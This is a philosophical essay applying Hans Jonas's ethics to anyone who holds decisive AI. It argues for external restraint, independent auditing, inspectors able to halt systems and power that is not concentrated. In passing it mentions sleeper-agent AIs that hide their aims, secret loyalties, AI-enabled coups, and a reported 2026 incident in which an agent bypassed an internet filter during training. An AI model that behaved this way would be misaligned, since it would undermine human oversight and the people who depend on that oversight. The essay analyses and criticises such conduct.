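If someone who held decisive AI no longer needed anybody's work, strikes and civil disobedience would no longer put pressure on her. Living adults could then do no more to help or harm her than the unborn can. They could still argue with her, but she could ignore them. A theory of what we owe to people who can't repay or resist us therefore fits this case better than one based on mutual advantage.

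### Jonas in recent writing about AI

Most writers who apply Jonas to AI discuss the technology in general. Wojewoda (2025), in *The Ethics of Responsibility*, takes from Jonas the ideas that we should think about harm in advance, that responsibility is asymmetrical, and that it comes with causal power. His main example is Lavender, a system the Israeli military used to mark suspected militants in Gaza. By his account, the army reduced human oversight to a minimum although the system was wrong in about 10% of cases. He concludes that the more autonomy people give a machine, the further they separate themselves from what it does. This warning applies well to holders of decisive AI, who would act mostly through machines.

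Wojewoda's version of asymmetry is less useful here. He means that people can't expect a machine to behave responsibly, whereas Jonas meant the inequality between the powerful and those who depend on them. Wojewoda also bases moral responsibility on voluntarily accepting a commitment. By that standard, someone who held decisive AI but had never promised anything would owe nothing, while Jonas believed they would still have obligations. Wojewoda assigns responsibility to programmers, trainers, robot builders, owners and users. He hopes that institutions will make good practical judgement a habit, but he doesn't say what an owner has to do that a user doesn't.

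Henriques (2025) takes a more definite position in *Entre a destruição e a redenção*. He defends the American AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who in 2023 called for an indefinite worldwide halt to the training of the most powerful systems, with air strikes on data centres that broke it. Henriques draws on Jonas's principle of giving bad forecasts more weight than good ones. He argues that if the critics of AI are right and nobody stops, everyone dies, but if they are wrong and everybody stops, we lose only some technical progress and some competition. This underestimates the possible losses, because air strikes could start a war and the lost progress might include medicines. Henriques admits that a halt looks utopian. He quotes the journalist Ezra Klein's observation that if one company slows down, another will speed up, but doesn't ask what the first company should do about it.

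The German philosopher Eva Buddeberg comes closest to tying duties to power. Her *Shared Responsibility for the Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) draws on Jonas through Apel, and on the American political theorist Iris Marion Young, who held that everyone who takes part in an unjust structure shares responsibility for changing it, according to their position and power. Buddeberg applies this to AI companies, their users and the badly paid workers in East Africa and South-East Asia who label the data. She thinks the companies' power is unprecedented, so by her own principle they should owe the most. But she argues mainly for a continuing public discussion of the norms that guide AI, and does not list what the most powerful owe.

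Other works are more general still. In *La última frontera de la filosofía*, Moreta Reyes (2025) combines Jonas's idea of duty with Parfit's way of comparing outcomes and Bostrom's work on extinction risk, and ends with a research agenda. In *AI and Human Responsibility*, Kuzmenko, Khalipova and Lesnikova (2026) call for "red lines" based on the difference between calculation and what they call spiritual rationality.

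Jonas's concepts suggest five duties for a holder of decisive AI. She should learn the effects of her power before using it, refuse to gamble with humanity, keep other people able to govern and correct her, accept outside restraint, and work to end everyone's dependence on her. Jonas never applied these duties to AI, so they are only candidates. They also aren't much use unless we can say who has them, what would breach them, and how an outsider could detect a breach.

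### Learning the effects first

Whoever can order an AI system into use, such as a chief executive or a defence minister, has a duty to find out first what it could do. A minister would breach this duty if she put an AI in charge of armed drones before anyone had checked whom it would obey. Outsiders can look for a breach by checking whether the drones went into service before the tests were finished. They can also ask which test results would have made her hold the drones back, because if none would have, the tests were a formality.

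Testing how a system behaves may not be enough to certify it. Researchers have already built experimental "sleeper agents", AI systems that hide their aims until they can act on them. Forethought expects secret loyalties to be very hard to detect, especially if the builders' technology is far ahead of the inspectors', so it wants auditors to examine the training data and the code as well as the finished system.

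The tanker's problem is also more severe with AI. Forethought thinks future systems could do a month's thinking in a day, or even a year's. A company board that met every Monday would then have about seven months of thinking to review, or seven years at the faster speed. If people can't check the work more often than that, they have to slow the system down.

### Refusing the wager

The duty not to gamble with humanity binds everyone who could call the project off, including the company's board and any government able to forbid it. They would breach it by accepting a well-grounded chance of extinction in return for faster growth or better medicine. An article in TheCollector raises the question of whether Jonas's ban on staking everything for the promise of a better life applies to AI. It seems to, at least where people give that promise as their reason for going ahead.

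Henriques cites a survey published in 2022 in which AI experts gave a median estimate of 10% for the chance that people will fail to stop advanced AI from causing extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss. This is an opinion about future AI in general, so it can't show that a particular company is breaching the duty. But the estimate is too high for a company to dismiss the possibility as fantasy.

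Outsiders can check whether the company wrote down in advance how much risk would make it stop, even though they can't see the probability itself. They can also check whether someone who owned no shares in the company estimated the risk, and whether the company stopped when the estimate exceeded that limit.

Humanity could also lose the wager without dying out. *Technology as a Threat to the Image of Human Being* (de Oliveira, 2025), an article mostly about biotechnology, quotes Jonas's worry about "increasing social manageability at the price of individual autonomy". A holder who kept everybody healthy, amused and obedient forever would have gambled away what Jonas called humanity's essence. The estimate should therefore count permanent subjection as a disaster. Holders can easily overlook this, because a system that always obeys them seems perfectly safe to them.

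### Leaving people able to refuse

Jonas said that a statesman must not turn his possible successors into lackeys or automatons. AI could let a statesman replace them with machines. The duty to keep others able to govern therefore falls first on governments, but also on the companies that supply them with AI.

In one of Forethought's scenarios, a popular president installs AI systems throughout the executive branch and demands that they put his directives first. Officials resign, but he carries on without them. He has breached the duty by the time the systems are running, even if all his directives so far have been sensible.

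An outsider can ask how many people would have to cooperate for an illegal order to take effect. Coups have succeeded with only a few battalions, but even those contain hundreds of people who might refuse. A general whose drones obey only him needs nobody else's cooperation. Forethought recommends that armed forces buy AI from several suppliers and that no single person direct enough of it to stage a coup. Unless the government keeps the contracts and the chain of command secret, outsiders could use them to check whether both recommendations are being followed.

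Viktor needed ten years to fill his government with people who agreed with him, and some of them might still have changed their minds. A ruler with obedient machines could staff a government with them much faster, and nobody could rely on the machines to reconsider.

### Restraint from outside

A holder who passes all these tests today might fail them later. In the German preface to his book, Jonas asked for an ethics that would use "voluntary brakes" to keep human power from becoming a misfortune. But if a holder can remove her own restraints, everyone else depends entirely on her willingness to keep them. Jonas's preference for giving bad forecasts more weight than good ones suggests that she should allow for the possibility that she will become worse, or that someone worse will replace her, and let other people restrain her while she is still willing.

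A company can accept restraint but can't pass laws, so legislators and courts have a duty to provide that restraint. The company's chief executive has a duty to accept it, which she would breach by keeping a private copy of the system with its safeguards removed, or by shutting out auditors whose findings she disliked. Forethought wants security that holds even against a company's senior executives. It also points out that some safeguards, such as government oversight, can't be removed unilaterally.

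Outsiders could test the restraint with an unannounced drill. A regulator would order the company to halt its largest system for a day, and inspectors would check whether the system stops. If it stops only because the chief executive agrees, the restraint is still voluntary.

### Ending the dependence

Someone who holds decisive AI has power over adults, as a statesman does, so she should aim at their independence from the start. She bears this duty more than anyone else, because people can't free themselves from a power they can't resist. She would breach this duty by keeping the AI after the danger that justified it had passed, or by buying every firm that might have matched it.

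Each year, outsiders could ask what would happen if the holder switched off her system. If farms, hospitals and courts could no longer work without it, people have become more dependent on her, whatever she promised. The outsiders could also count how many independent bodies have comparable systems.

Sharing the system widely can be dangerous. Suppose it can design a virus that would kill nearly everyone, and the holder gives it to 1,000 organisations. None of them dominates the others, but if each has a 0.1% chance of misusing it in a given year, there is a 63% chance that at least one will. Forethought recommends sharing capabilities with several independent stakeholders, a compromise between one holder and a thousand. The holder may do better to destroy the most dangerous capabilities, provided that nobody else will rebuild them.

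### Six months ahead

Suppose a company called Alder is a year away from building decisive AI. Its rival, Birch, is six months behind and takes fewer precautions. Alder's engineers believe their system has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe and Birch's would have a 30% chance. Alder can stop, race on, use its lead to block Birch, or hand control to a public body.

If Alder simply stops, Birch will finish in eighteen months, and by Alder's estimates the risk will rise from 10% to 30%. Jonas would hesitate to recommend stopping, because he holds people responsible for what they fail to do. Continuing to race looks like the gamble he forbids, but he allows a leader to stake everything to avert the greatest evil, and Alder can say that Birch's system is that evil. If this exception covers humanity as well as nations, it permits Alder to keep racing.

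Birch can use the same argument. Its engineers trust their own work, so they put their own risk at 10% and Alder's at 30%. Both companies therefore race, and neither has time for proper tests, which raises the risk to 20% whoever wins. Each still prefers 20% to the 30% it expects if it drops out, so Jonas's exception still permits both to race. If six more months of testing would have cut the original risk to 4%, then by following the exception separately, the companies have exposed everyone to five times the risk they could have reached by agreement.

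Alder should therefore rely on the exception only under two conditions. Someone outside the company must compare the risks, because each company may sincerely believe the other is less scrupulous. Alder must also publicly offer to stop if Birch does, with inspectors checking both. Apel set a similar condition for departing from the rules of free argument.

If Birch refuses, Alder can still spend five months of its six-month lead on testing and finish first. If each month of testing reduces the risk by one percentage point, Alder's risk falls from 10% to 5%. So the exception justifies only as much speed as Alder needs to stay ahead. But Alder won't know exactly how far behind Birch is, and anyone who wants to hurry can assume that the gap is small. The comparison also becomes useless if outsiders put the two risks at 25% and 30%, since their estimates could easily be wrong by more than the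 five-point difference.

Alder could ask a court to block Birch by enforcing a safety law, which would leave the decision to the court. It could also use its AI to break into Birch's data centres and wreck them. This would reduce the immediate risk, but a company that can disable any rival at will already has something close to decisive AI and has begun to use it without anyone's permission. If Birch were based in a country with nuclear weapons, the attack might also start a war. Buddeberg sees a parallel with the nuclear arms race, because the possibility that one side will use military AI seems to force everyone else to develop it, at least for defence. An attack on Birch would give other countries a good reason to develop it faster.

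Handing control to a public body may be safer if citizens can dismiss the people who run it. But Forethought counts heads of state among those most likely to stage an AI-enabled coup, and advises governments not to centralise development in one project unless this is necessary to reduce other risks. Public bodies can also be slow. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Dario Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, the slow-talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings*. Amodei has an interest in the question because he runs the AI company Anthropic, but the difficulty is real. If a slow institution took over a fast system, whichever official could act quickly might end up making most of the decisions.

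A better arrangement would divide control of Alder's system. Only Alder could run it, but a public inspector could halt it, and Alder couldn't overrule the halt. This seems to leave everyone else safer than if either had complete control. Dividing control doesn't stop Birch, so Alder would also have to make its public offer and use its lead for testing. Even then, Birch might win, and the outcome might be terrible even though Alder had done everything Jonas could reasonably ask.

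### What companies did in 2026

Nobody has shown that any company or government holds decisive AI, so the duties don't yet apply in full. But in 2026 several companies made commitments about increasingly powerful systems, and we can ask how far outsiders could check those commitments.

In February, Anthropic rewrote its main safety policy. Anthropic had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor (2026) reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This resembles Alder's case. A company that is far ahead can use its lead to work on safety, while one that isn't may continue development. Jonas's exception could support such a rule, but only if continuing is less dangerous than letting the competitor win.

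The new commitment is also harder to check. Outsiders once had to judge only whether the safeguards were adequate, but now they also have to judge how far ahead Anthropic is, which depends partly on competitors' unpublished work. *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy* (Anthropic, 2026) now makes more use of risk reports and safety roadmaps. These may help people learn about the dangers, but they don't replace the promise to stop.

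In September, Amodei published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development...* (ANI, 2026) reports that he proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that the industry coordinate its pace, and that countries cooperate. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for anyone else. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, agreed that the industry had to slow down in this way and promised to match the commitment on evaluators. Elon Musk, whose company xAI also builds AI models, posted "Dario is right". *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (ETV Bharat, 2026) reports that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied there was no need for an industry-wide slowdown and pointed to his own company's delay.

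Alder owes Birch roughly a public proposal to coordinate, and would hope for a reply like Altman's. But Musk's post didn't commit him to anything, whereas outsiders can check whether the evaluators have arrived, what they may examine and whether they may publish bad news. Evaluators who can only watch help the company and the public learn, but they restrain the company only if somebody has the power to act on what they find.

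Later that month, OpenAI went beyond a promise and paused some of its own work. On 20 September, during training, one of its agents (AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves) got around a filter on internet addresses and sent a query to an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that training run, then announced a pause in "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models, Press Trust of India (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*. In *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites...*, the Associated Press (2026) instead linked the pause to incidents over the summer. Reuters (2026) added in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that the company had dropped a release planned for October.

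Jonas would have reason to approve of the pause, since a captain who can't see far enough ahead ought to stop, though he would want her to slow down before the first near miss. The cancelled release also suggests that OpenAI's tests could change its plans. But OpenAI said it would resume training when *it* was confident that it had additional safeguards. Outsiders can't tell whether that confidence is justified unless they can test the safeguards themselves, and the company still decides whether to resume.

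On 29 September, President Trump signed an accord with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press (2026) in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. Trump called it "morally binding", but NDTV Profit (2026), in *'Robust Internal Control'*, reported that it was voluntary and legally unenforceable. A company could therefore withdraw if it found its auditor inconvenient, so the accord is not a dependable check. It does give the public a standard to hold the companies to, and some may not want to be seen breaking it.

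These terms apply to companies, although a president could become a holder too. Earlier in September, Trump said the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president (Axios, 2026, *Trump says a strong, smart president is the only 'guardrail' AI needs*). This guardrail has the same weakness as Jonas's well-informed tyranny, since it protects people only while somebody suitable is in office. On 4 October, Trump put Jay Clayton in charge of a new "Super Intelligence Force" (Gizmodo, 2026, *Trump Names National Intelligence Director as New 'Super Intelligence' Czar*). If this body comes to oversee the accord, its head will answer to one of the accord's signatories.

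### Helplessness that somebody caused

Children are born helpless, but a holder of decisive AI may have acquired her power by making capable people helpless, taking away their ability to strike, vote her out or build something of their own. This is the most important difference between her and a parent.

Suppose a driver carelessly knocks down a cyclist, breaking both her legs, and then visits her every day with soup. He ought to bring the soup if she needs it and nobody else can, but he also has to answer for the accident and help her walk again. If he hid her crutches so that she kept needing him, his kindness would be part of the wrong. In Jonas's terms, he has both formal responsibility for what he did and substantive responsibility for her welfare. A holder of decisive AI who made other people helpless has both responsibilities too, so looking after them well isn't enough.

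People under a holder's control also wouldn't grow out of their dependence as children do, and it could outlast them. Forethought warns that the leaders of a coup could use AI systems to pursue their goals far into the future. The holder's duty to end the dependence therefore comes less from Jonas's example of the newborn than from the ordinary principle that people should repair the damage they do. This makes the duty easier to defend, since the principle doesn't depend on his metaphysics.

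A holder of decisive AI could object that people made themselves dependent on it when firms replaced their staff with her systems, armies bought her drones, and customers enjoyed the lower prices. On Young's view, they do share some responsibility, but in proportion to their power to act differently. A shopkeeper who uses AI because all her competitors do had much less power to prevent this dependence than the company that supplied everybody.

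A new chief executive who inherits decisive AI has a substantive responsibility from her first day, even if she did not make anyone helpless, because she has power over people who need her to use it well. Jonas also thought that governments inherit their predecessors' wrongs, and it seems reasonable to say the same of a company that keeps the benefits of earlier wrongs.

### Whether anyone may acquire it

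In January, Amodei wrote that humanity was "about to be handed almost unimaginable power" (quoted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, 2026). But people, including those at Amodei's company, are building this power, so we can ask whether it is permissible for them to do so.

Jonas's reversal of Kant seems to cover only what people owe once they have power, even if they usurped it, and not whether they may take it. Under that principle alone, a company could take control of the world and begin to do its duty afterwards. Jonas's account of the statesman doesn't rule this out either, because he admires people who seek power for the good of those they will govern.

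Anyone who tries to build decisive AI already has a lot of power through money, computers and skilled staff, and Jonas's rules apply to how they use it. If the project might cause human extinction, the ban on total wagers applies before the system is finished. If success would leave nobody able to refuse or correct the builder, then succeeding breaches her duty to keep others able to govern, even if she means to rule kindly. Churchill took an office that already existed, and Parliament could remove him, whereas nobody could remove a holder of decisive AI. So Jonas's theory seems to forbid acquiring this kind of power, though it doesn't forbid seeking power in general.

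The exception for averting the greatest evil might permit someone to acquire decisive AI if a worse holder would otherwise acquire it first. But anyone who relies on this exception is claiming an emergency power, so she ought to give it up when the emergency ends. Once she has decisive AI, nobody can make her keep a promise to do so. The inspectors would need their own means of halting the system by the time it became decisive. Since nobody is likely to know exactly when that will be, Alder should give them that power while it is only six months ahead, when Birch, the courts and its own staff could still resist if it broke its promise.
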